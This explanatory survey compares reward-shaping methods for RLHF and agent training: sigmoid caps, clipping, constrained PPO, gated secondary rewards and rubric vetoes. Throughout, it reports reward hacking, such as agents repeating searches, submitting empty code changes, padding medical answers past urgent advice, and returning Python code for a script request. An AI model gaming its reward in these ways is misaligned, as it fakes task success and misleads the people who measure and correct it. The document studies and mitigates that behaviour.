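
### Where the learning signal fades

The table shows how much the policy's reward increases when the reward model's score, r, rises by one point under the hard ceiling, min(r, 5), and the smooth cap, sigmoid(r − r_ref), when the reference response scores 0.

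| Score so far | Unshaped reward | Ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 |

The sigmoid weakens the incentive to raise the score from the start, so other terms in the reward gradually outweigh it. By default, the training also subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model. At a score of 0, the sigmoid reward for one more point offsets the penalty for 46 units of divergence, but at a score of 6 it offsets the penalty for only about 0.3 units.

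In a standard reward model, the sigmoid of the difference between two responses' scores is the estimated probability that people would prefer the first response to the second. The policy's reward is therefore the estimated probability that its response beats the reference response, and it gains little by raising that probability from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent.

The flattening also weakens any penalty that the designer applies before it. The code used by Fu and colleagues deducts 0.01 for every token beyond 300 and then applies the sigmoid. Exceeding that limit by 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.231 for a response that would otherwise match the reference's score, but by only 0.004 for one that would otherwise beat it by 6 points.

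### What happened to the answers

The next table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rates are adjusted for judges' preference for long answers. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward. The last column uses the saved version of each run that had the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts.

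| Treatment | Reward used in training | After one epoch | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.10% | 70.48% |
| Mean rescaling | (r − μ) ÷ s | 0.03% | 69.88% |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0% | 70.55% |
| Log-sigmoid | log sigmoid(r − r₈₅) | 47.56% | 72.24% |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | 66.98% | 68.95% |
| Sigmoid | sigmoid(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 69.43% |

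The sigmoid prevented a collapse, but it did not produce a better model than the best ones from the other treatments. Even the unshaped run at one point produced a version that won 70 per cent of comparisons. A designer with a trustworthy judge could have stopped training there and got the same quality, so the sigmoid's advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know when to stop.

The four-point gap between the sigmoid and min-max rescaling is less certain. The results give one figure per method, with no spread across repeated runs, and the gap is smaller than the variation between identical runs in Verma's calculation. The difference is clearer in a longer test of two epochs, where the min-max run deteriorated and the sigmoid run did not.

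Reward hacking may also usually be less severe than the near-total collapse of the unshaped run suggests. Fu and colleagues tuned the training settings to keep the reward model's score rising, which made the policy more likely to reach outputs where the score is wrong.

The sigmoid did not always prevent reward hacking. When they trained Meta's Llama3-8B on a different set of dialogues, its win rate stayed above 60 per cent from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but then it too began to show signs of reward hacking. Their measurements suggest that the sigmoid still gives the policy a substantial incentive to raise its reward past the point where win rates fall. Across the treatments, win rates tracked the reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference until that estimate passed 0.8, and then dropped suddenly. For a single response, 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the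 reference, where the slope of the sigmoid is still 64 per cent of its maximum.

### A fixed limit and a limit that moves

Clipping puts an upper limit on the reward, just as the ceiling does, yet it failed completely while the ceiling helped. In the training curves, lowering the ceiling raised the win rate and held down the reward model's score, much as raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 did. (The ceiling has no benchmark figure, so the evidence for it is thinner than for the sigmoid.)

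The clip probably failed because its upper limit rose with the mean score. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The limit is then 2, much stricter than a ceiling of 5. As the policy improves and the mean rises to 2, 4 and 6, the limit rises to 4, 6 and 8. In the experiment, the unshaped and clipped runs began to deteriorate when scores reached about 6. The clip's limit eventually passes that level, while a fixed ceiling of 5 stays below it.

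Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require a run with the clip fixed at its starting value and everything else unchanged. Unlike the ceiling, the clip also has a lower limit, so a disastrous response receives the same reward as one that is a standard deviation below average. This could have contributed to the failure.

The other treatments fit the idea of a moving limit fairly well. Mean rescaling resets the scale around the policy's current performance, so an extra point never loses its value, and that run also collapsed. Min-max rescaling divides by the full range of scores seen so far, so each extra point is worth less as the range widens, and that run held up for an epoch.

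The log-sigmoid run shows that a fixed upper bound isn't enough if the curve flattens too late. The reward can never exceed zero, but the curve is centred on r₈₅, the 85th percentile of the reference scores, rather than on an ordinary reference score. If reference scores have a standard deviation of 2, the centre is about 2 points above their mean. At high scores, another point then adds about eight times as much reward as it would under the ordinary sigmoid.

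An uncentred sigmoid of the raw score did significantly worse than one centred on a single reference response, and using ten references added little. Learning was slow with a curve that started flat and levelled off abruptly, and hacking still appeared later. Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the sigmoid gives the least noisy training signal of any curve of its type, but the proof fails, so only the experiments support the sigmoid's particular shape. The proof's central equation requires a rising curve that bends upwards everywhere, and no such curve can level off at 1.

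### Less exploitation or a steadier critic?

A limit on the reward could help in two ways. It could stop the policy from being optimised towards scores that no longer reflect quality, which is the usual account of over-optimisation. It could also make PPO work better, because the critic learns by minimising its squared error and very large rewards make its target noisy. The critic's bad predictions then produce erratic updates to the policy.

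Fu and colleagues favour both explanations. For the second, they show that the critic's error was smaller and steadier under the sigmoid. Part of that is automatic, because shrinking a reward's range from ten points to one divides squared errors by a hundred even if the critic is no more accurate relative to that range.

Their GRPO experiment, with groups of five responses, is more informative because GRPO has no critic. The sigmoid did only slightly better than the unshaped reward, and they saw no reward hacking in any GRPO run. Win rates fell late in training, but so did the reward model's scores. The result suggests that unstable training accounts for much of the damage under PPO, because removing the critic should not have eliminated the problem if exploitation of the reward model were its only cause.

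It doesn't settle the matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose five responses lead the reference by 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 points. Without shaping, the best one has an advantage of 1.41. Under the sigmoid, the five rewards differ by less than 0.006, but the best one still has an advantage of 1.07. The effect should therefore be smaller under GRPO even if over-optimisation were the main problem. The collapse under mean rescaling also counts against the critic explanation, since mean rescaling keeps rewards on a small, stable scale that should have suited the critic well.

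A third possibility is that the sigmoid helps by making the KL penalty relatively stronger, as any treatment that shrinks the reward does. The sigmoid shrinks each point of reward to a quarter of its value or less. Fu and colleagues partly rule this out with a run that raised the KL penalty to 0.1. That run ended with reward-model scores similar to the sigmoid run's but consistently lower win rates.

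### Giving each component its own limit

The idea that a reward stops being useful beyond a certain score predates these experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect without the expense of human raters. It used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, so researchers could observe the two models' scores diverging.

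*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended this to rewards with several components. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component, METEOR, scored how much the reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. Their held-out measure was an average of other automatic scores for the quality and variety of the text.

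To find each component's limit, they trained the model on that component alone, with no KL penalty, and plotted the held-out measure against the component's score. In both cases the measure rose and then fell. They call the component's score at the peak the proxy point.

The two proxy points depend on each other because the components are correlated, so training on one changes the score on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the held-out measure as a function of both scores, and its peak was at a different place from the two points they had found separately. Aiming for this joint peak gave better results than aiming for the separate points. Setting each component's cap in isolation can therefore put every cap at the wrong value.

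Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each component at its proxy point:

minimise KL(π, π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every component i

Here π₀ is the starting model, vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ is that component's proxy point. The algorithm gives each component an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates it as training goes on:

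ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

The step size η sets how fast the weight changes. The weight grows while the average is below the proxy point and shrinks when the average is above it, and it can become negative. A negative weight penalises extra score, whereas an ordinary cap only stops rewarding it. The constraint applies to the average and not to each response, so it shares the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in limits on averages when errors are heavy-tailed.

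This method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too low gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, and setting them 10 per cent too high led to over-optimisation.

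Capping alone does not explain the success. A variant that treated the proxy points as minimum scores did almost as well. The variant closest to a set of caps, which maximised the combined reward while keeping each component below its point, did worse, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The two best variants both pull the policy back towards the starting model once it has reached its targets.

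Finding the targets is the computationally demanding part. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them during a single run of double length, periodically checking the held-out measure and adjusting the targets. This saved much computation, though one search settled on a peak that was not the highest. Both methods use the same measure to set the limits and evaluate the result, so it is no longer fully held out. The ceiling of 5 in the later PPO experiments has the same problem, since it is just below the score at which win rates fell. A designer with a new reward model would need some outside measure of quality to find that score.

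### What later tests did to the idea

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried constrained PPO on a larger scale, with a seven-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of three sizes and a gold model based on Llama3-8B. The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing, so a fixed proxy score did not correspond to a fixed level of quality.

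Dai and colleagues also sorted responses by whether every token was plausible given the proxy model's training data. When all the tokens were plausible, the proxy agreed with the gold model on which of two responses was better 76 per cent of the time. When some were not, agreement fell to 58 per cent, not far above chance. The policy produced more of these unfamiliar responses as training went on. Two policies can therefore have the same average score, one by writing good, familiar answers and the other by writing strange ones that the proxy overrates, and a cap on the score does not distinguish between them. Dai and colleagues instead assign the lowest possible value to unfamiliar tokens and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. In their tests this gave the highest gold scores, although the judge was again a model.

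Other work concerns the multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues noted that their method's guarantee covers only the average of all the policies it passes through, not the final one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model, and replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and seeks a guarantee for the final policy.

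Group-relative training can make a growing penalty multiplier ineffective. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) set a limit on how often a model that reads images and text could give harmful answers, and let a multiplier, λ, grow while the model exceeded that limit. The multiplier scaled the penalised reward by 1 + λ, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled that factor. λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without affecting the policy, and 10.2 per cent of answers were harmful, against 8.9 per cent under standard GRPO.

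The same experiments set a second limit, on refusals, but an automatic scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The multiplier therefore kept rising, even though the model was wrongly refusing only 2 per cent of harmless requests by the judge's count.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also looks for ways to combine components so that a larger multiplier leads to stricter enforcement. One way, used in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), is to compute a separate advantage for each component and apply the multipliers after the division, so that it cannot cancel them.

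### Simple caps on secondary rewards

Many current systems use a simpler version of the same idea and cap only the auxiliary reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) rewards correct solutions and adds a bonus for each tool call, but caps the bonus so that the agent does not call tools unnecessarily. It also caps its length penalty, which is zero up to a safe length, grows steadily as the response nears the maximum length and stops at −1. Engineers have put similar caps on rewards for making GPU code faster.

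*AdaptR1* (2026) trains a model to skip its reasoning step on the easier parts of a question. It warns that a reward for efficiency can dominate training if it has no ceiling. Even a limited reward needed careful tuning. A weight of 0.1 gave too weak a signal, and a weight above 0.4 drew training away from answering correctly. When the confidence threshold for earning the reward was below 0.6, the model skipped reasoning it needed and its answers got worse. When the threshold was above 0.8, the model earned the reward too rarely to learn from it.

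## Experiments that pay secondary rewards only when the task is done

A gated bonus rewards only successful attempts, whereas a capped bonus also rewards failed ones, up to its limit. Verma gives the fullest account of an agent trained first without a gate and then with one. The agent is a four-billion-parameter language model that answers factual questions by querying a fixed index of Wikipedia.

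Verma began by rewarding correct answers alone. Accuracy levelled off at around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published search agent with three billion parameters. The reward gave the model no guidance on when to search or how to use the results, so Verma moved to a sum of five terms:

R = f1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × search cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed commands

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, grounding measures the overlap between the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and redundancy measures how similar the queries are. The reward code received only the transcript and the correct answer, so it had to parse the transcript for everything else.

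### Reward up, accuracy down

The table follows the run. Exact match is the share of held-out questions on which the agent's answer matches the correct one in full.

| Step | Training reward | Exact match | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | 88% grounding, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapse | Poor | Outputs grow until they hit the length limit |
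| 1,416 | Collapse again | Poor | Same failure with the length limit doubled |

Doubling the length limit did not help, so Verma concluded that the problem was the summed reward, which gave credit for grounding and tidy tool use whether or not the answer was right. The test rules out a short length limit as the root cause of the collapse, but it does not show that the summed reward caused it. Verma later links many of the project's collapses to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which can happen under any reward.

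The fall in accuracy by step 1,000 fits the explanation better. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the log records about one query per question. Searching once is an easy way to score well when the rewards are added together, because it takes little work and the agent can earn the grounding bonus by repeating words from the passage it retrieves.

F1 itself may cause part of the fall. If the correct answer is "Ouagadougou" and the agent replies "Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso", F1 is 0.5 but exact match is zero. An agent whose answers grow longer can therefore keep much of its reward while its exact-match score drops. In an earlier chapter, Verma cites the same two exact-match figures as a failure of the F1 reward, without mentioning the other four terms. A gate that opens on F1 would not correct that failure.

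### The repair

Verma kept the five terms but multiplied the last four, together called the auxiliary sum, by a function of F1:

R = f1 + f1 · σ(f1) × auxiliary

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the multiplier rises from 0 for a wrong answer to about 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

Verma prefers this curve to an on-off gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, because group-relative training only compares the scores of finished attempts and never differentiates the reward function. In practice, the curve scores a half-right answer with good sources above one without them, whereas a gate that opened only for perfect answers would give both the same score.

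### Loopholes in the formula

The weaknesses below come from working through the formula and are not behaviour that Verma observed.

When F1 is zero, the gate removes deductions as well as bonuses, so an agent that repeats the same query and writes malformed commands scores the same as one that fails after a single sensible search. The reward therefore discourages waste only on questions where the agent gets at least part of the answer, and a weak agent gets little training against wasteful behaviour.

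On questions that the agent answers well, the opposite problem can arise. A perfect answer scores 1 + 0.73 × auxiliary, which is negative if the auxiliary sum falls below about −1.37. A completely wrong answer would then score higher, at zero. Smaller deductions can also rank a half-right answer above a perfect one. If the auxiliary sum is −1.2, a perfect answer scores 0.123 and a half-right one scores 0.127. Whether the sum can fall this far depends on the weights and on how many searches the agent can make. Verma's agent was limited to four turns, which may have kept the deductions small.

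*Search-G1* (2026) describes a reward for another search agent that avoids the second problem. The first search carries no penalty, and further searches incur a single fixed penalty, η, however many there are, so a correct answer always earns at least 1 − η. The reward also ranks invalid outputs below wrong answers and wrong answers below correct ones, so a badly formed output still lowers the reward when the agent fails.

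In later advice on agents that use websites, Verma recommends penalising malformed commands, unsafe actions and repeated loops even when the task fails, but rewarding efficiency only when the agent succeeds or makes verified progress. An agent can avoid penalties for malformed commands by writing them properly, but the surest way to avoid penalties for searching is to stop searching. If penalties for searching also applied to failures, the best response to a hard question would be to give up at once.

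### What the comparison runs support

Verma also trained versions of the agent with parts of the reward removed, and the results support the gate less strongly than the original collapse does. The version trained on the ungated sum did not collapse this time, although it did worse than the gated version and its performance declined. The version rewarded for F1 alone collapsed instead. It kept issuing searches without becoming more accurate, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

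Verma therefore credits the additional terms with preventing collapse and the gate with making learning more effective. The terms help partly because they distinguish between attempts with the same F1 score. If every attempt at a question is perfectly correct, F1 alone gives them all the same reward and the model learns nothing, but a deduction for wasted searches still favours the attempts that waste fewer.

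A version with a constant gate did worst. If the gate was literally constant, the formula reduces to a plain sum with different weights, so the weights or chance variation between runs, rather than gating, must explain why it did worse than the ungated sum. Either the weights or chance could also explain part of the gated version's lead. Verma describes these results in words, without scores to show how large the differences were.

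The tests of individual terms are incomplete, so it is not clear which terms the agent needs. The run without the grounding bonus ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without search costs at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy deduction had not produced a result.

The accuracy figures are uncertain as well. Early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The best version of the agent scored 66.7 per cent on one such set of trivia questions, from TriviaQA, but 55.6 per cent on a set of 500. In two later evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, that version averaged 30.8 per cent and 23.1 per cent. It ranked first among the related versions both times, but Verma does not resolve the 7.7-point difference between the two averages, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall that first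 revealed the hacking.

The headline results also do not isolate the effect of the gate. The gated agent averages 28.2 per cent on Verma's scorecard, against 33.9 per cent for the smaller Search-R1, although the agent is ahead on two of the six datasets. It scores 61.1 per cent on TriviaQA and 33.3 per cent on the Natural Questions dataset, the same figures Verma gives for an earlier experiment that rewrote the description of the search tool. Raising the turn limit to four had also added about 15 points on questions that need several searches.

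### Software agents that learned to submit

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tested a gate on a task where success was much rarer. Their agent, a model with three billion parameters, had 15 turns to fix a reported bug in a software repository and submit the change. The outcome reward had four levels:

| Result | Outcome reward |
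|---|---|
| The submitted change passes the tests | 10 |
| The submitted change fails the tests | 0 |
| The agent submits without changing anything | −1 |
| The agent never submits | −2 |

Each turn could earn up to 0.4 more points: 0.1 for a well-formed command, 0.1 if it ran successfully, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool. If these points add up across turns, 15 turns of harmless commands earn 6 points, and an agent that never submits finishes with 4. An agent that edits the code and submits on its fifth turn finishes with 2 unless the change works.

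Training on the plain sum led to this kind of behaviour. The total reward rose while the outcome reward fell, and the model kept calling grep, a text-search command, until it ran out of turns.

Gated Reward Accumulation ranks rewards by priority and cancels the lower ones when a higher one is negative. Points for individual turns count only if the agent submits a code change, even one that fails the tests. The next table gives results averaged over three random seeds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports.

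| Training | Submitted anything | Submitted a change | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

This is clearer evidence than Verma's that a gate can prevent a collapse, because the two versions started from the same model and differed only in how they combined the rewards. But the gated agent fixed no more bugs than it had before training. It mainly learned to submit. At step 75, about 71 per cent of its attempts ended in an empty submission, up from 28 per cent before reinforcement learning. The outcome reward encourages this, since an empty submission scores one point more than no submission.

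The condition for opening the gate is also a proxy, because any edit satisfies it, even a pointless one. On a second benchmark of 50 Linux kernel crashes, the share of attempts that submitted a change rose from 12 to 42 per cent after 75 steps, but the agent fixed none of the crashes.

Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold that the agent had to reach for the turn points to count. When the points always counted, both submissions and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps. When they counted only if the agent had fixed the bug, the agent improved more slowly than when any submission was enough. The best threshold was therefore one that the agent could already reach some of the time.

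### A judge that searched too much or too little

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a gated reward to train a judge, a seven-billion-parameter model that picks the better of two long answers. The judge can first search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. A correct pick earns 1, and choosing suitable tools earns up to 0.5 more, but only if the pick is correct.

Removing the gate led the judge to search excessively in both training and evaluation. When the tool reward was removed altogether, the judge stopped using its tools, picked an answer directly and became noticeably less accurate. The gated reward avoided both problems. The evidence for excessive searching is a training curve and a description of the behaviour, so the effect of that searching on accuracy is unclear.

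Doubling the tool reward while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference, with average accuracies of 89.6 and 86.9 per cent. This suggests that a gated bonus needs less careful weighting than an ungated one, although both figures are below the 91.3 per cent that Hu and colleagues report for the judge in their main results.

A gate is easy to use when the task is to choose between two answers, because a guess is right half the time and so the secondary reward is paid often from the start. For the same reason, the gate only halves the tool-use reward for a judge that calls the right tool, ignores its output and guesses. That judge still receives 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 without the gate.

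### Hard gates, soft gates and separate scoring

One experiment favours a hard gate over a soft one. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems that mostly ask for a proof. A correct proof earned a reward of 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning, which a language model scored from 1 to 5. The trained model solved 45.7 per cent of test problems with a hard gate, 41.3 per cent with a soft gate that still gave wrong proofs some reward, and 39.1 per cent with no gate.

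The test had only 46 problems, so these percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 solved, too small a difference to rank the three designs. Without a gate, 34 per cent of the wrong proofs received at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so the ungated reward often rewarded convincing wrong proofs. A gate does not entirely remove that risk here, because a language model also decides whether the proof is correct, and a sufficiently convincing wrong proof could pass the gate and receive the bonus. In a blind check of 20 randomly chosen responses, the researchers agreed with the automatic verdict on 19.

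A gate's effect also depends on how the training algorithm combines the rewards. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. They found that this gate raised accuracy more consistently and increased overlong answers much less under GDPO, their method, which scores each reward separately within the group before adding the results.

Verma found that separate scoring did worse on the search agent because it gave minor terms such as redundancy as much influence as correctness. The number of terms may explain the disagreement. With equal weights, correctness has half the influence when there are two terms but only a fifth when there are five.

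### When the gate never opens

The main drawback of a gate is that it can stop learning when success is rare, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With eight attempts per question, all eight fail in 17 per cent of groups if the model's success rate is 20 per cent, in 66 per cent if it is 5 per cent, and in 92 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

Verma saw something similar when training a larger model on competition mathematics with a simple right-or-wrong reward. The reward and the training loss were both zero on about 70 per cent of steps. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning on the remaining steps.

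A gate that gives secondary rewards only when the task is done helps on questions the model has no hope of answering, where simply adding the rewards together would train it only to collect bonuses. But an agent that cannot yet write a valid command must learn to do so before it can complete any task, and gating the reward for valid commands removes the incentive to learn.

Longer training does not necessarily help a model that never solves the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. All four failed, including two that ran about five times as long as the others. One method rewarded progress at intermediate steps, but it estimated progress by how often the model went on to succeed from each point, and the model never succeeded. When the starting model succeeded about 20 per cent of the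 time, all four methods solved the task.

One remedy is to give partial credit that doesn't depend on complete success. Verma's gate does this by using F1, so it opens a little for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. For website tasks, Verma recommends rewarding progress only when a check confirms it, for example that a form contains the right values, not just that the agent clicked on it. With partial credit, the agent may settle on an intermediate level, as the software agent's empty submissions show.

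Designers can also let complete failures earn a small fraction of the secondary rewards. However, when training divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny fraction removes the gate's protection in groups where every attempt fails. Verma suggests using a graded gate early in training and a hard one once the model succeeds some of the time.

Another remedy is supervised training beforehand, in which the model imitates successful examples. Sun and colleagues first trained their agent on about 3,000 recorded attempts by the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. Afterwards it submitted a code change in about a fifth of attempts but fixed a bug in only one of 500. Imitation had made a gate that requires a code change usable, since all eight attempts in a group would fail it only about 17 per cent of the time. A gate that requires a working fix was still unusable, because all eight would fail it about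 98 per cent of the time.

Easier tasks can also get learning started. Verma advises starting with problems that the model already solves occasionally, then increasing the difficulty. Tu and colleagues kept the same problems but gave the model solutions to the earlier parts of each problem as hints during training. On a test without hints, the model solved 30.4 per cent of problems after training without hints, 39.1 per cent after training with hints written by another model, and 45.7 per cent after training with expert solutions. In similar experiments with three other models, hints taken from unrelated problems brought no consistent gain, so the benefit came from the content of the hints rather than the longer prompts.

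## Experiments with vetoes and all-or-nothing criteria

A gate on success needs a test of success, such as a known correct answer. Medical advice and creative writing have no such test, so designers often use a checklist, also called a rubric. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the average of the marks, sometimes weighted by importance.

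Suppose a parent reports that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The checklist for grading the answer has three equally weighted criteria: it should tell the parent to get urgent medical care, explain how to take the baby's temperature, and mention fluids. The table compares the average score with two stricter rules.

| Answer covers | Average | All three must hold | Zero without urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
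| Temperature and fluids | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent care only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the three criteria ranks the dangerous answer above the one that gets the main decision right. Requiring all three gives both answers zero. A veto on the essential criterion ranks the dangerous answer below the other, provided the designer knows which criterion is essential.

Labelling a criterion as essential has little effect if the reward is a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs its checklist-writing model that omitting an essential criterion "invalidates the response", but with a weighted sum, the response loses only that criterion's weight. If a checklist also has 29 minor criteria of weight 1 each, the essential one would need a weight above 29 to outweigh them combined.

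### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this problem in a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, with about 30 criteria per question. Coverage is the model's score on question-specific criteria like those in training. Appropriateness is its score on held-out criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model that was not used in training assigns both scores.

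Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appears after more than 2,000 characters.

The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

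Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five bundles and pays for a bundle only if all its criteria hold:

R = Σ (bundle weight × product of its marks) ÷ total weight

Suppose an all-or-nothing bundle has five criteria and the model meets each of the first four half the time, independently. Meeting the fifth then earns the bundle's reward only 6 per cent of the time. If the model meets each of the four 90 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 66 per cent. The reward therefore favours completing one bundle over meeting the easy criteria in several. ProRubric also rewrites each bundle as a short description with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the bundle, such as delaying urgent care.

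The next table compares ways of combining the marks. Each result is an average over three training runs. All the trained models used the same questions and optimiser. The word-for-word version bundles the original criteria without rewriting them.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
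| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Word-for-word bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Bundling the criteria without changing them recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and heavier weights recover almost none. This is good evidence that summing the criteria's scores is itself harmful. Partial credit and a single overall mark work just as well as all-or-nothing marking, so the result is not evidence for all-or-nothing marking in particular. None of these three methods rewards any criterion separately.

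Every version also stays at least 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this to the reward still adding up across bundles, so that extra material still earns reward. The one-bundle version counts against this explanation, because it has nothing left to add up, yet its appropriateness is the same and its answers are almost as long. The checklists may require so much that only long answers satisfy them, and they lack a criterion against excess. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as word-for-word bundling did, and to 43.1 with ProRubric. The paper leaves this criterion out of its method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

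The strictness of the one-bundle version also meant that all eight attempts earned the same reward in about two thirds of its rollout groups, and the model learned nothing from those groups as a result.

ProRubric worked better with a moderate KL penalty, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty. In medicine, a model trained to copy high-scoring responses did better still on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

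Whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model overall depends on the judge. In blind comparisons without a checklist, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 33 per cent of the decided cases and another in 80 per cent.

### A veto for each known exploit

In *CARE*, Li and colleagues average the scores on ordinary criteria and make only the criteria that forbid an exploit all-or-nothing. During training, a judge compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the response seems to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Any later response that violates a prohibition earns zero.

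One user, for example, wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the checklist asked only whether the output was a script. The model returned Python code, and the judge added a rule against programming scripts.

Li and colleagues tested several versions on a seven-billion-parameter model, using three benchmarks. Arena-Hard covers general requests, and the other two test instruction-following. Higher scores are better on all three.

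| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Prohibitions averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Prohibitions as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Vetoes without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The vetoes beat averaging on every benchmark, but the gaps are small, and only the full method has results from repeated training runs. The veto is not the main source of CARE's gain on Arena-Hard, since the other half of the method, which writes more demanding quality criteria, scored 9.3 there on its own.

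When the judge had no reference answer, its decisions about exploits were less reliable, and the vetoes left the model worse at following instructions than having no vetoes. Two stronger models both endorsed 65.3 per cent of these decisions, compared with 95.2 per cent when the judge had a reference answer. This audit checked whether the prohibitions were justified, but not how accurately the judge applied them to later responses, which could add further errors.

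*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a wider veto. A confirmed violation cancels credit for a correct final answer as well as for meeting other criteria. This reduces the incentive to exploit the reward, but it also means that a false alarm takes away more deserved credit.

### A veto that pays nothing for good conduct

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a veto that cancels only part of the reward. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on three reward components: a preference score learned from about five million human votes, a checklist of requested content, and a checklist of unwanted additions. After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards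 photorealism when the prompt specified another style.

They then trained a second model with a detector for each exploit. If z is an image's preference score and v is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the new score is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

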